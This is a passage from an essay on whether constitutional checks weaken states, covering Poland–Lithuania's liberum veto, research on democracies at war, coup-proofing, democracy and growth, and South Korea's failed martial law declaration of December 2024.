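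Some of this came before Parliament's victory. The Crown stopped leasing customs collection to private contractors in 1671 and excise collection in 1683. But Brewer thinks that Parliament's consent made heavy taxes easier to accept, and that its constant questions about money encouraged officials to keep better accounts. His account fits badly with North and Weingast's argument that England had lost its central administrative machinery in 1641, and that without it neither king nor Parliament could interfere much with private property. That may be true of the regulation of trade, but excise officers interfered a good deal with British brewers.

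In Hamilton's terms, Britain made decisions slowly but carried them out quickly. Ministers had to win a vote before they could impose a tax, but salaried officials then collected it, even from counties that had voted against it.

### Taxes per head

Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, collected central tax revenues for twelve states between 1500 and 1800. They divided each state's revenue by its population, and then by the daily wage of an unskilled city worker to allow for differences in prices and income. The result is the number of days such a worker needed to earn the average tax per person.

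| State | Did the ruler need an assembly's consent to tax? | Taxes per head, late 1700s |
|---|---|---|
| Poland–Lithuania | Yes, and for much of the century the consent of every deputy | Under 5 days' wages |
| Britain | Yes, by majority | 10 to 20 |
| France | No national assembly met between 1615 and 1789 | 10 to 20 |
| Prussia | Mostly not | 10 to 20 |
| Dutch Republic | Yes, and in principle the consent of every province | Over 20 |

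In the early sixteenth century, most of these states collected no more than five days' wages per head in tax. Poland's revenue stayed roughly at that level, rather than falling from a higher one, while its neighbours' revenue grew. Revenue also stayed low in the Ottoman Empire, which had no such parliament.

The Polish figures are the least reliable. According to Karaman and Pamuk's *Online Appendix for "Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe"*, the Commonwealth's finances remained decentralised, and for some years the data leave out Lithuania. The figures may also omit money that local assemblies raised and spent. But the gap with Prussia is so large that these errors are unlikely to explain it, and money that local assemblies keep does not pay for a national army.

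France and Prussia show that a state did not need a parliament to collect a lot of tax. France had far more people to tax than Britain did, but it had trouble keeping its promises to lenders. The French government partly defaulted in 1770, and in 1788 it ran out of credit and suspended payments. This forced the king to summon the Estates General, the national assembly that his predecessors had avoided for more than 170 years.

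### Was it really the veto?

Poland–Lithuania had very few towns of any size. Karaman and Pamuk find that, across twelve states, a powerful assembly by itself made no clear difference to how much a state could tax. Its effect depended on the kind of economy it represented. In wartime, assemblies were better than unchecked rulers at raising taxes in countries with many towns, and worse in countries where nearly everyone lived on the land. The effect reverses where roughly 8 per cent of people live in cities of at least 10,000. In the eighteenth century, England was well above that level and Poland far below it.

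They suggest that merchants had reason to pay for a strong state because it could protect their trade, and that their wealth was hard to seize by force. Landowners lived off peasants they controlled themselves, and feared that a strong central government would take over that control. An assembly helped landowners organise against it.

One set of estimates in the appendix shows roughly how much an average amount of war for the period raises taxes in the same decade. In a country where 2 per cent of people live in cities, the increase is about two days' wages per head without an assembly that controls taxation, and less than a fifth of a day's wages with one. Where 20 per cent live in cities, the increase with an assembly is nearly half a day's wages. The same estimates imply that war would reduce taxes by four days' wages under an unchecked ruler in that more urban country, which is hard to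 believe. The data contain few such rulers, so the exact sizes are much less reliable than the general pattern.

Karaman and Pamuk's measure records only whether an assembly controlled taxes, so it treats the Sejm and the British Parliament alike. The poor results of rural assemblies persist when they leave Poland out, so the liberum veto does not account for them. A Sejm that voted by majority would therefore probably still have raised less than Parliament did.

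Noble privilege is a closely related explanation. Nobles made up perhaps 8 per cent of the Commonwealth's population, paid little tax, and kept townspeople almost entirely out of the Sejm. A majority of them could have denied the army money even without the veto. But Prussian nobles had similar power over their peasants, and Prussia built one of the best armies in Europe. In 1653 its ruler confirmed the Brandenburg nobles' authority over their estates in return for money for his soldiers, and he later taxed without asking them. A state could therefore be strong despite noble privilege, but Prussia's ruler became strong by escaping the assembly's control.

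Weakness was more dangerous for the Commonwealth, which lay on open plains between three expanding powers, than for Britain, which an enemy could reach only by sea. Parliament could argue at length about the army because the navy protected the country from invasion. But Prussia lay on the same plains as Poland, with scattered territories and poor soil, and its rulers responded by arming. Poland's position therefore helps explain why its neighbours could destroy it, but explains much less well why it was nearly defenceless when they did.

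The veto became a habit only in the decades after war had devastated the country. A Cossack revolt that began in 1648 and a Swedish invasion in 1655 ruined large parts of the Commonwealth and killed a substantial share of its people. Before then, it had managed with the principle of unanimity while it was a major power, because dissenting deputies usually gave way. Defeat and poverty may have made deputies more stubborn and easier to bribe, and their stubbornness and corruption may in turn have weakened the country.

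Foreign interference is harder to separate from the veto, because foreigners used the veto to interfere. They also bribed politicians in other countries. In the late 1670s, Louis XIV's ambassador in London paid members of the House of Commons who wanted their king to disband his army. But he was helping an opposition that already existed, and one extra vote rarely decided anything in the Commons.

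Sweden is a better test. From 1719 to 1772 its parliament, which decided by majority, dominated the government. France, Russia and Britain spent heavily on the rival parties, and Russia and Prussia agreed to uphold the Swedish constitution, much as they did the Polish one. Majority voting did not keep foreign money out, but foreign powers had to finance whole parties, and they competed with one another. The parliament could still pass taxes. In August 1772, two weeks after Russia, Prussia and Austria signed the first partition of Poland, King Gustav III seized power from the Swedish parliament in a nearly bloodless coup. Sweden lost much of its parliamentary government but remained independent.

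The Dutch Republic complicates the case against unanimity. Its central assembly in principle needed all seven provinces to agree on war, peace and new taxes, yet the Dutch paid more tax per head than anyone else in Karaman and Pamuk's data. The Republic had only seven vetoes, compared with about 180 in Poland–Lithuania, and the province of Holland, which paid more than half of the common budget, could put heavy pressure on the others. The provinces also had many merchants with a common interest in defending trade. Unanimity was still risky. In 1684 the city of Amsterdam, with French encouragement, blocked a plan to raise extra troops against France.

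The difference between Poland and Britain was therefore more specific than the number of checks, since a British tax also needed several veto players to agree. But a majority of the Commons could commit everyone, including the members who had voted against, and the promise lasted until the same institutions agreed to change it. In Poland, the deputy who was easiest to bribe could undo what all the others had promised, and those offering bribes included governments that gained from the country's weakness. The comparison can't show how much the unanimity rule and bribery by hostile governments each contributed, because Poland had both and Britain had neither.

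The years after 1788 provide a better comparison, because the country, the nobles and the neighbours stayed the same while the voting rule changed. The confederated Sejm decided by majority, and in its first month it voted to enlarge the army to 100,000 men. The next year the nobles taxed income from their own land at 10 per cent and income from Church land at 20 per cent. The tax raised much less than they had hoped, and they had to lower their target for the army, but by 1792 they had at least doubled its size.

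Other things had changed besides the voting rule. The first partition had frightened the nobles, and Russia's war against the Ottomans gave them a few years without much interference. Even so, they did more for the army in four years than the Sejm had in the previous seventy. Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792. In May it sent nearly 100,000 soldiers into the Commonwealth, whose new army was still much too small to stop them.

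## Do governments with more checks fight worse or grow more slowly?

Poland–Lithuania and Britain differed in too many ways to show whether checks generally weaken a state. Political scientists and economists have looked for a broader answer in records of wars and economic growth from most of the world. Nearly all their studies compare democracies with dictatorships, which isn't quite the same as comparing governments with more and fewer checks. In 1700, Britain's parliament could refuse the king money even though few people could vote. Nearly all British adults can vote today, but a government with a firm majority in the Commons faces few vetoes.

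Most of the war studies measure democracy with an index called Polity, which scores each country from −10 to 10. The score depends on how leaders reach office, how freely people can compete in politics, and whether anyone can restrain the chief executive. Restraints on the executive account for up to 7 of the 20 points between the lowest and highest scores. Because the total combines elections and checks, a result based on it can't show which of them mattered.

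### Counting victories

Reiter and Stam (2002) found in *Democracies at War* that democracies had won more than three quarters of the wars they fought after 1815, whereas a state with no advantage would expect to win about half. Many people have doubted that democracies can fight. After the Union army's defeat at Bull Run in 1861, William Tecumseh Sherman wondered whether a democracy could produce the discipline that separates an army from a mob.

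Democracies might win more wars only because they tend to be rich or have strong allies. Reiter and Stam tested this with a statistical model that estimated how much each of several factors changed a state's chance of winning. Their data had 197 entries, each recording whether one state won or lost one war. More democratic states still won more often after the model accounted for each state's own strength, its allies' strength, the terrain and the strategies on each side.

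Their main explanation is that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully. A president who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office too, so she has a strong reason to start only wars she expects to win. A dictator who loses a war can jail the people who complain. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, adds that elected leaders also get better information. Newspapers and opponents can challenge a bad plan, and generals are more likely to give honest advice if they are promoted on merit and don't fear punishment for bad news.

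Reiter and Stam also argue that democracies produce soldiers who show more initiative in battle. They reject several other explanations, including that democracies win because they are richer or because other democracies help them.

Reiter and Stam's argument about secret operations bears most directly on checks. Elected leaders who act covertly avoid having to win consent, and Reiter and Stam argue that democracies then behave more like other states and get involved in hopeless ventures. A well-known example is the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, when about 1,400 Cuban exiles secretly trained by the United States invaded Cuba and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Reiter concedes that secrecy is a problem for the theory, because governments sometimes have to plan a war in secret to keep a military advantage, and they then lose the benefit of open debate.

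### Which wars are fair tests?

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, objected that most of the wars in these data are poor tests of whether democracy helps a country win. The usual list includes the Second World War as a single democratic victory, but Desch divided it into three wars. In 1940 Germany quickly beat France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, although it had slightly fewer soldiers and produced less steel than they did combined. The Soviet Union was then mainly responsible for defeating Germany, which kept about 85 per cent of its army on the eastern front for most of the war. Japan lost to countries that produced thirteen times as much iron and steel as it did.

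Desch set aside wars in which a dictatorship supplied most of the winning side's strength, one side was more than twice as strong on most measures, or one side cared much more about the outcome. He also changed some results that he thought earlier researchers had recorded wrongly. Only 21 of the 75 wars were left. The last column of the table shows the probability of getting at least as many wins by tossing a fair coin for each war.

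| Wars since 1815 | Won by the democratic side | Lost | Share won | Chance of doing as well with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a clear democracy | 23 | 5 | 82% | Under 0.1% |
| All with one side more democratic | 36 | 15 | 71% | Under 1% |
| "Fair" wars with a clear democracy | 6 | 3 | 67% | 25% |
| "Fair" wars with one side more democratic | 12 | 9 | 57% | 33% |

Democratic states still won more often than they lost, but the advantage in the fair wars could easily be luck. Israel accounts for three of the six victories in the third row. In the larger data set, Britain, Israel and the United States make up more than half of the entries for the most democratic states and three quarters of those states' victories. These three countries also have very different numbers of checks, so their shared success can't show whether extra veto players help or hurt. The United States has two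 powerful chambers and a separately elected president, while Israel has one chamber that chooses the government.

Desch also reran the statistical model on the fairer cases and found that democracy no longer had a significant effect, meaning that chance could explain the result. The estimated effect of one more point on the Polity scale stayed at 0.036 after he removed the doubtful cases, but its margin of error more than doubled because only 34 of the 197 entries were left. His simplest model implies that moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raises the chance of winning from about 41 to 69 per cent in the full data, and from about 24 to 51 per cent in the reduced data. Removing the doubtful cases therefore made the evidence for an effect much weaker, but it didn't produce evidence that democracy makes no difference.

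It's also debatable whether a study should leave out very unequal wars. Desch agrees that they should count if a country's form of government caused the inequality. Britain's checks may have done so, since lenders who trusted Parliament's promises helped the country pay for larger forces than you'd expect from its population. Leaving out the wars Britain won through superior resources could then remove the advantage that a study of checks should measure.

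Desch's more basic objection is that whatever makes a country democratic may also help it win. Wealth and a sea border, for example, can help a country both hold elections and maintain a good navy. Britain was winning wars long before most British men could vote. It won 35 of about 43 after 1648, while France won 18 of 31. Desch uses this to argue that Britain's wealth and safe position mattered more than democracy. But Parliament firmly controlled public money from 1689, so Britain's record is much better evidence against the importance of elections than against the importance of checks.

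### Draws, allies and rebels

Reiter and Stam's analysis left out wars that ended in a draw. This matters because a leader who fights for years without winning has not chosen well. Downes (2009) added the draws in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* and found that democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether they had started the war or been attacked.

Downes also studied how Lyndon Johnson's administration decided to escalate the Vietnam War. Senior officials knew they were probably heading for a long and costly stalemate. Johnson went ahead partly because he feared that withdrawing would cause a backlash at home and wreck his social programme. Having to answer to voters seems to have pushed him into a bad war.

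Reiter replied that Vietnam may be an exception, and that the decision was popular and had the opposition's approval. His theory allows for a public that wants war and pushes a reluctant leader into it. That is a reasonable defence, but it also shows that needing consent does little to restrain an elected leader when everyone agrees. In August 1964 Congress authorised Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia with only two votes against in the Senate and none in the House, so in Tsebelis's terms the President had absorbed the other veto players.

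Desch's rerun of Reiter and Stam's fuller model also gives reason to doubt that careful choice explains the whole pattern. In it, democracy helped countries that were attacked almost as much as countries that attacked first. A country under attack hasn't chosen the war, although it may sometimes have been able to give in instead. If the advantage is real, some of it probably comes from how democracies fight or who fights beside them.

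Allies may better explain why democracies tend to win wars. In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss studied wars from 1816 to 2000 and found that democracies fought in larger coalitions, and that states in larger coalitions won more of the major wars. Accounting for coalition size removed most of democracy's direct effect on winning, and all of it in some versions of the analysis.

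This result could still support an argument for checks if checks help a country attract and keep allies. Ajin Choi argues in her exchange with Desch, *Democracy and Victory: Fair Fights or Food Fights?* (2003), that alliances of democracies are more effective partly because their governments are transparent and have more veto players. A government that needs several bodies' agreement to change policy will find it harder to abandon an ally halfway through a war. North and Weingast made a similar argument about Britain's lenders.

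Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, compared similar wars against rebels from 1800 to 2005 and found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war. Comparing similar wars matters because democracies have tended to fight rebels abroad, as occupiers who could go home, while most dictatorships fought them on their own territory. The common claim is that democracies do worse in these wars because voters tire of casualties and journalists report atrocities. Lyall points out that most research behind this claim looked only at democracies, so it couldn't show that dictatorships do better.

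These criticisms leave fairly weak evidence that democracies fight better than dictatorships, but there's no good evidence that they fight worse. This casts doubt on the claim that a free country will usually lose to an unfree one. It doesn't show that a country could add more checks without losing fighting power.

A list of wars also leaves out the times a country gave in without fighting. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia, which was France's ally. They lost a strong line of fortifications and a friendly army of more than thirty divisions, but this doesn't count as a defeat in the war data. If cautious leaders make concessions to avoid wars they would lose, their win rate will overstate their security.

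The evidence is thinnest for the kind of war that most worries people who fear falling behind a rival, a war between great powers of similar strength. Such wars have been rare since 1815, and the only one since 1945 may be the Korean War, in which American and Chinese soldiers fought to a draw. Desch's counts leave that war out.

### What dictators pay for safety

An unchecked ruler can go to war without a legislature's permission, but he has to worry that his own army will overthrow him. Measures that make the armed forces less able to do this are called coup-proofing, and they often make the forces worse at fighting. Unlike checks on a government, which are meant to protect the public from its rulers, coup-proofing protects the ruler from his officers.

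Rulers who fear a coup commonly create rival forces, such as a presidential guard or party militia, which report to them separately from the army. These forces can resist the army if it attempts a coup, but in a war the two may compete for equipment and fail to coordinate. Such rulers also promote officers for loyalty and keep talented ones away from important commands, because a general whom soldiers admire could lead them against the government.

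The third method is to restrict training. Large exercises teach units to move quickly and cooperate, which are also skills needed to seize a capital. A ruler who fears a coup may forbid them and discourage commanders from talking to one another. When an enemy attacks, officers who have always needed permission from the capital are unlikely to improvise.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) shows how much these choices can matter by comparing armies that all served authoritarian governments. South Vietnam had generous American support, but its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, feared his officers, so he promoted loyal men and gave them overlapping chains of command. North Vietnam's communist leaders were much less worried about a coup, so they could promote and train people for battle, and their army was generally more effective.

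Saddam Hussein began Iraq's war with Iran in 1980 with an army he had organised largely to keep himself in power, and it performed badly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he came to fear defeat more than he feared his generals. He allowed more realistic training, gave commanders more freedom and rewarded competence more often. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook the peninsula in less than two days. Better organisation was only part of the reason, since Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons. But the army fought noticeably better under the same dictator once he stopped treating it mainly as a threat.

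Joseph Stalin went through something similar on a larger scale. Between 1937 and 1939 he had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals shot or tortured to death, along with many other senior officers. The army then struggled against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and suffered enormous losses when Germany invaded in 1941. In October 1942 he stopped political commissars from sharing authority with commanders, and he increasingly let his best generals run their own battles. The Soviet Union eventually won, with terrible loss of life. A powerful dictatorship can therefore survive even severe coup-proofing, especially if it has the people and industry to absorb early defeats and enough time to change course.

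In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) measured coup-proofing by counting the separate organisations in a country that could fight on land, adjusted for their size. They found that a country whose forces were more divided than its opponent's tended to do worse in battle, judged by the losses on each side. The study doesn't fully separate the effects of coup-proofing from those of the problems that lead to it, because a government that fears a coup may already have a poor and resentful army. Many of the big conventional battles in those years were also between Israel and its Arab neighbours, who differed in other ways too.

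Rulers do seem to get some protection in return. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) found that coup attempts were more likely to fail where rulers had built up security forces outside the army's control. Those forces had a reason to resist and made it harder for plotters to persuade everyone that the coup had already succeeded. But she did not find that they deterred attempts, and creating a new rival force could even provoke a coup by threatening the army's position.

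Diem's career shows both the benefits and the limits of coup-proofing. In November 1960 paratroopers surrounded his palace, and he kept them talking until loyal units rescued him. Three years later a better-organised group of generals isolated his remaining supporters, overthrew him and had him murdered. Throughout those years his precautions weakened the army while the communist rebellion grew.

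A fair comparison of checked and unchecked governments therefore has to include the inefficiencies that dictators create to protect themselves. A legislature can delay the purchase of tanks, but a ruler who fears his officers may buy the tanks and then refuse to let them practise. Many democracies avoid this problem because their officers accept that elections decide who governs. A disciplined ruling party can sometimes avoid it too, as North Vietnam's did.

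### Does democracy slow growth?

A country can also lose to a rival by becoming poorer than it. Comparing incomes across countries doesn't show whether democracy makes them richer, because rich countries may be more likely to become democratic. Comparing a country before and after it becomes democratic is also misleading, because dictatorships often fall during economic crises and the economy might have recovered whatever replaced them.

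Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson tried to address both problems in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). They studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, combining several existing indexes to classify each as a democracy or not in each year. Their main method compares each country with its own past and accounts for its income in the previous four years. In effect, it compares how countries fared after a slump if they became democratic with how they fared after a similar slump if they stayed dictatorships.

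"Democracy Does Cause Growth" found that becoming democratic raised income per head by about 20 per cent over the next 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. More investment, more schooling and better health seemed to account for much of the gain.

The effect is much smaller at first. In the main estimate, democracy raises income by about 0.79 per cent in the first year, and roughly 96.3 per cent of any gain lasts into the following year. Adding up all the gains gives the long-run effect:

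0.79% ÷ (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

This figure is quite sensitive to how long the gains last. If 95 per cent carried over each year, the total would be about 16 per cent, and if 97 per cent did, it would be about 26 per cent. The finding that democracy probably doesn't slow growth is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the benefit.

Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val reanalysed the same data in *Mastering Panel Metrics* (2019). They argued that the usual statistical methods are biased when a study follows many countries over many years. After correcting for this bias, they found an even larger long-run benefit.

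In *Matching Methods for Causal Inference with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* (2023), Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang instead compared countries that changed their form of government with others that had similar recent histories. Countries that became democratic gained little in the first few years, but countries that lost democracy became poorer. A few years may be too short for the benefits of better schools to appear. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent gain from democracy is the damage from losing it, and checks are supposed to prevent that loss.

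### Elections or checks?

Acemoglu and his co-authors measured democracy, so their result doesn't show whether a democracy would grow faster with more veto players. Witold Henisz came closer to testing this in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000). He built an index from the number of independent branches with a veto and how far their preferences differed, broadly in line with Tsebelis's theory. Countries whose governments faced stronger constraints grew faster. A likely reason is that investors worry less about a sudden tax or confiscation when no single leader can impose it. But secure and prosperous countries may also find it easier to keep their checks, and an average across all countries is weak evidence of whether one that already has many checks would gain from another.

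Dictatorships also differ in how many checks they place on the leader. In some, one person controls appointments and policy and can ignore his own party. In others, a ruling party or a group of officers can restrain the leader, even though the public can't vote any of them out. *The Personalist Penalty*, by Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu, separates these types and finds that growth was slower under personal rule, while dictatorships with stronger institutions didn't grow clearly more slowly than democracies.

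This is some of the best evidence that concentrated power itself harms the economy. If the absence of elections were the main problem, both kinds of dictatorship should have suffered. However, it's hard to measure how personal a regime is. Researchers may be more likely to call a ruler unrestrained after he has ruined the economy, and a leader may also seize more control because the economy is already failing. The finding also only partly supports the case for a liberal constitution, because a party committee that restrains a dictator may do nothing to protect his critics.

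### China

China is the obvious counterexample to the claim that democracies grow faster. Its income per head grew by roughly 8 per cent a year for three decades after 1978. At that rate, a country gains as much in under three years as Acemoglu and his co-authors expect a new democracy to gain in twenty-five.

China started out very poor, which left it plenty of room to copy technology and move farmers into factories. Its official figures may also be too high. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth with changes in night-time light seen from satellites and estimated that dictatorships exaggerate their yearly growth by about a third. Even if China's growth was a third lower than reported, it was still exceptionally fast.

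China's own history also fits the distinction between personal and shared rule. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the countryside rapidly. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it the following year, Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. The resulting famine killed tens of millions of people. After Mao died, his successors relied more on collective decisions, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms. China's long boom happened under these arrangements. China removed the term limit in 2018 under Xi Jinping. Growth has since been much slower, but it was already falling, and an ageing population and a troubled property market are important causes.

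So China's experience shows that a country can grow very quickly without elections or independent courts, for long enough to become a serious rival to any democracy, but it doesn't show that unlimited personal power is good for growth. Dictatorships have had some of the fastest growth on record and some of the worst collapses. The average result is little comfort to a democracy, because it has to compete with the dictatorships that succeeded.

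The averages may also be a poor guide to a rival that replaces soldiers and officials with AI, because no state in these studies had done so. Dictators have weakened their armies by dividing them and stopping them from training, because officers can disobey or conspire. A ruler with reliably obedient machines would have less reason to do this, although he would still have to trust whoever built and controlled them. That could remove some of the disadvantage that unchecked rulers have had in war.

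## Does friction stop people who try to seize power, or help them?

The main job of checks is to stop people from seizing power, and a country's war record and growth rate are weak evidence of whether they do. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers to shut down parliament, and about six hours later he gave up. Courts have since heard from many of the ministers, officers and police chiefs involved, so there is unusually good evidence about why he failed. Yoon also said he had acted because parliament was obstructing him, so both sides of the argument can cite his case.

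### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution allows a President to declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, after the Cabinet deliberates. The National Assembly, a single-chamber parliament, can end it by a majority vote of all its members, or 151 out of 300. Yoon's conservative party was well short of a majority.

Herald Business' *Was 'Suhoshin TF' organized in advance for martial law?* reports that Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the army units that defend the capital, phoned Colonel Cho Sung-hyun at 9.48 p.m. Lee said that something seemed to be happening and told Cho to mobilise a counterterrorism unit. Yoon was meanwhile gathering ministers at his office. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called in 11 of them, and several later testified that he had simply informed them of his decision. Nine others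 got notice too late or not at all. Yoon declared martial law on live television at about 10.27.

Police began closing the Assembly's gates before eleven, then let members through for a while. General Park An-su, whom Yoon had just made martial law commander, issued a decree banning all political activity. Choi's (2026) *Martial Law Commanders All Sentenced to Prison* describes how the police then shut everyone out, including members. Some climbed over the wall. By then Colonel Cho's troops were on their way. Segye Ilbo's *"Don't Cross Sogang Bridge" Colonel Goes to Trial* reports that his first battalion set off at about 11.10, and that seven minutes later he told his units to take batons and go to the Assembly.

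Special forces were coming by helicopter, but they had to cross restricted airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who approved flights there, held the helicopters back because nobody would tell him their purpose. Army headquarters overruled him, and the first helicopter landed shortly before midnight, about forty minutes late. Around half past twelve, soldiers broke windows and climbed into the main building. Parliamentary staff had blocked the corridors with furniture, and some sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

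In the judgment that removed Yoon from office, the Constitutional Court found that he had told the special forces' commander, Kwak Jong-keun, that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum, and that Kwak's men should break down the doors and drag everyone out (English text in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, 2025). At 12.43 Lee passed a similar order to Colonel Cho. At 1.01 the Assembly voted to end martial law, with 190 members in favour and none against, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*. The soldiers soon began to leave, but Yoon did not lift martial law until about half past four.

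### What the law contributed

The rule meant to slow Yoon down at the start did very little. He seems to have planned to speak at ten, and waiting for a quorum of ministers delayed him by less than half an hour. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports that an appeal court thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements. But the Cabinet could deliberate, not refuse. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court called the meeting little more than a formality that could not have constrained him. The majority therefore declined to treat Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's proposal to call the meeting as proof that he wanted to help Yoon. Three justices dissented because they thought Han could see that the meeting would become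 a pretext. If they were right, requiring the meeting without letting ministers refuse was worse than requiring no meeting, because it made an illegal act look more lawful.

The rule that worked let the Assembly end martial law quickly. It required only one vote in one chamber and no one's signature, and the Assembly voted about two and a half hours after the declaration. If the constitution had required two thirds of the members to end martial law, as it does to impeach a President, the 190 votes would have been ten too few. Four days after the declaration, the Assembly tried to impeach Yoon and failed because most of his party walked out, leaving it short of the 200 votes it needed. It succeeded on 14 December.

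The United States has the opposite arrangement for national emergencies, because under *Chadha* the President can veto a congressional resolution to end one. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him. Making emergency powers easy to revoke matters as much as making power hard to use, which is what defenders of friction usually want.

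### What the soldiers and citizens contributed

The Constitutional Court found that the vote was quick because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. In September 2026 a district court in Seoul reached a similar conclusion when it sentenced five commanders. Lee had told his troops to go unarmed, and they used no direct force at the scene. According to Choi, the judges counted this in Lee's favour but attributed the result to reluctant field officers and soldiers and to the crowd outside. They also gave Park some credit for forbidding the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds.

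Hardly anyone openly refused. More often, people worked slowly or questioned their orders. Military counterintelligence, for instance, had orders to seize or copy the Election Commission's servers, but its own lawyers objected, and officers on their way there loitered at shops and rest stops.

Tom Davidson warned that a coup can succeed if most of the army merely stands aside. In Seoul, standing aside helped the Assembly instead, because Yoon needed people to do something difficult and unpleasant, while the Assembly only needed to be left alone long enough to vote. Passive officials therefore help whoever can win without them. If Yoon could have kept power just by announcing it, the same passivity would have favoured him.

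Colonel Cho, the officer most famous for refusing, is also the hardest to assess. He became a national figure for telling a battalion not to cross Sogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly. But Kyunghyang Shinmun's *"Don't Cross Sogang Bridge"* reports that when the battalion's commander reached the bridge at about 1.04 and asked what his mission was, Cho said they had to drag out everyone inside the Assembly. Cho didn't tell them to wait nearby until about twenty minutes later. The Assembly had already voted at 1.01, so that order cannot have saved the vote, though it may have prevented a clash afterwards. Cho maintains that when he got the 12.43 order, he realised the operation was illegal and urged Lee to reconsider. If so, he may have slowed the operation before the vote in a way that the times of his orders don't show.

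### Was it just badly planned?

News Ghana calls Yoon's attempt poorly planned. He announced it on television before his troops were in place. He left broadcasters on the air and phones working, so Assembly members could learn what was happening and call one another. Soldiers did cut the power to part of the Assembly building, but not until a few minutes after the vote.

Some people had prepared for it, though. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, had written notes about arresting 14 prominent people and securing the Election Commission's servers. The court found that events largely followed these notes, as Choi reports, and that Lee had written down a plan the day before to seal off the Assembly. But the judges found too little evidence that Park, who was supposed to run martial law, had taken part in the planning.

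Much of the apparent incompetence in Yoon's attempt to seize power probably came from having to keep it secret while relying on so many people. He could not brief hundreds of officers and soldiers in advance without risking that one of them would tell a journalist or a member of the Assembly. So the pilots could not give a reason for their flight, and battalion commanders arrived without knowing what they had come to do. Yoon could still have avoided some of his mistakes, for example by moving earlier against the television stations.

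No court has tried to work out how much each cause mattered, and I doubt anybody could, because the causes depended on one another. The delays would have achieved little without a rule that let 151 members end martial law, and the rule would have been useless if soldiers had reached the chamber first and obeyed their orders. A better plan might have overcome both. Prosecutors also allege that Yoon told Lee after the vote to carry on, since he could declare martial law a second or third time. Yoon apparently did not consider the vote final, but the soldiers had stopped.

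### The price of hesitating

Courts have since been deciding what officials in that position owe the public. A district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026, and he has appealed. UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* says a ruling is due on 26 January 2027. The five commanders received between nine and 18 years. Kwak got the shortest sentence, partly because he had told investigators the truth early. Park argued that the defence minister had mentioned charges of insubordination. Lee Min-young (2026), in *Military Leaders Get Heavy Sentences for Joining Martial Law*, reports that the judges rejected this excuse because Park knew there was no emergency like a war and could have advised the President against martial law.

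The first special counsel, a prosecutor appointed for these cases, decided not to charge Colonel Cho, and the defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. But a second special counsel indicted him in August 2026 for sending troops to the Assembly. Ha (2026), in *"Don't Cross Sogang Bridge" Cho Sung-hyun Also Indicted*, quotes an official from the first team as saying that prosecuting soldiers for failing to refuse orders was judging them with hindsight. Lawyers also worry that witnesses who helped convict the generals will stop talking or change their stories.

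Officers risk a court martial if they refuse outright and the coup succeeds, or prison if they obey and it fails. Those who stall can apparently be decorated, prosecuted, or both. Prosecuting officers who obeyed at first and then stalled gives others a reason to refuse earlier, but it also gives those who have already obeyed less reason to change their minds halfway through, as some of Yoon's soldiers did.

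The Supreme Court has since made convictions harder. In November 2026 it ruled that insurrection requires an intent to undermine the constitutional order, or at least a willingness to accept that outcome, and that knowing it might happen is not enough. As of early December, 56 people faced insurrection charges, 15 of whom had been acquitted in their first trials, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Appeals could still change some of the findings about that night.

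### Which kinds of power-sharing protect democracy?

One failed attempt cannot show which checks work in general. Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm looked for a pattern in "Safeguarding Democracy" (2017), which covers democracies around the world between 1975 and 2015. They sorted the rules that share out power into three kinds:

| Kind | What it does | Examples | Link with democratic survival |
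|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Guarantees particular groups a place in government or a veto | Reserved seats, compulsory coalitions, group vetoes | Better, but only after a civil war |
| Dispersive | Gives power to regions | Elected regional governments that control taxes, schools or police | Worse after a civil war |
| Constraining | Puts some acts beyond the government's reach | Independent courts, a ban on serving soldiers in the legislature, protected religious freedom | Better, with or without a recent civil war |

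The vetoes in the first row are the modern ones most like Poland's, and they seem to help only where groups have recently been killing each other and need a guarantee before they will stop. By contrast, most of the constraining rules protect certain people and institutions from whoever governs, without requiring extra people to agree before the government builds a road or changes a tax.

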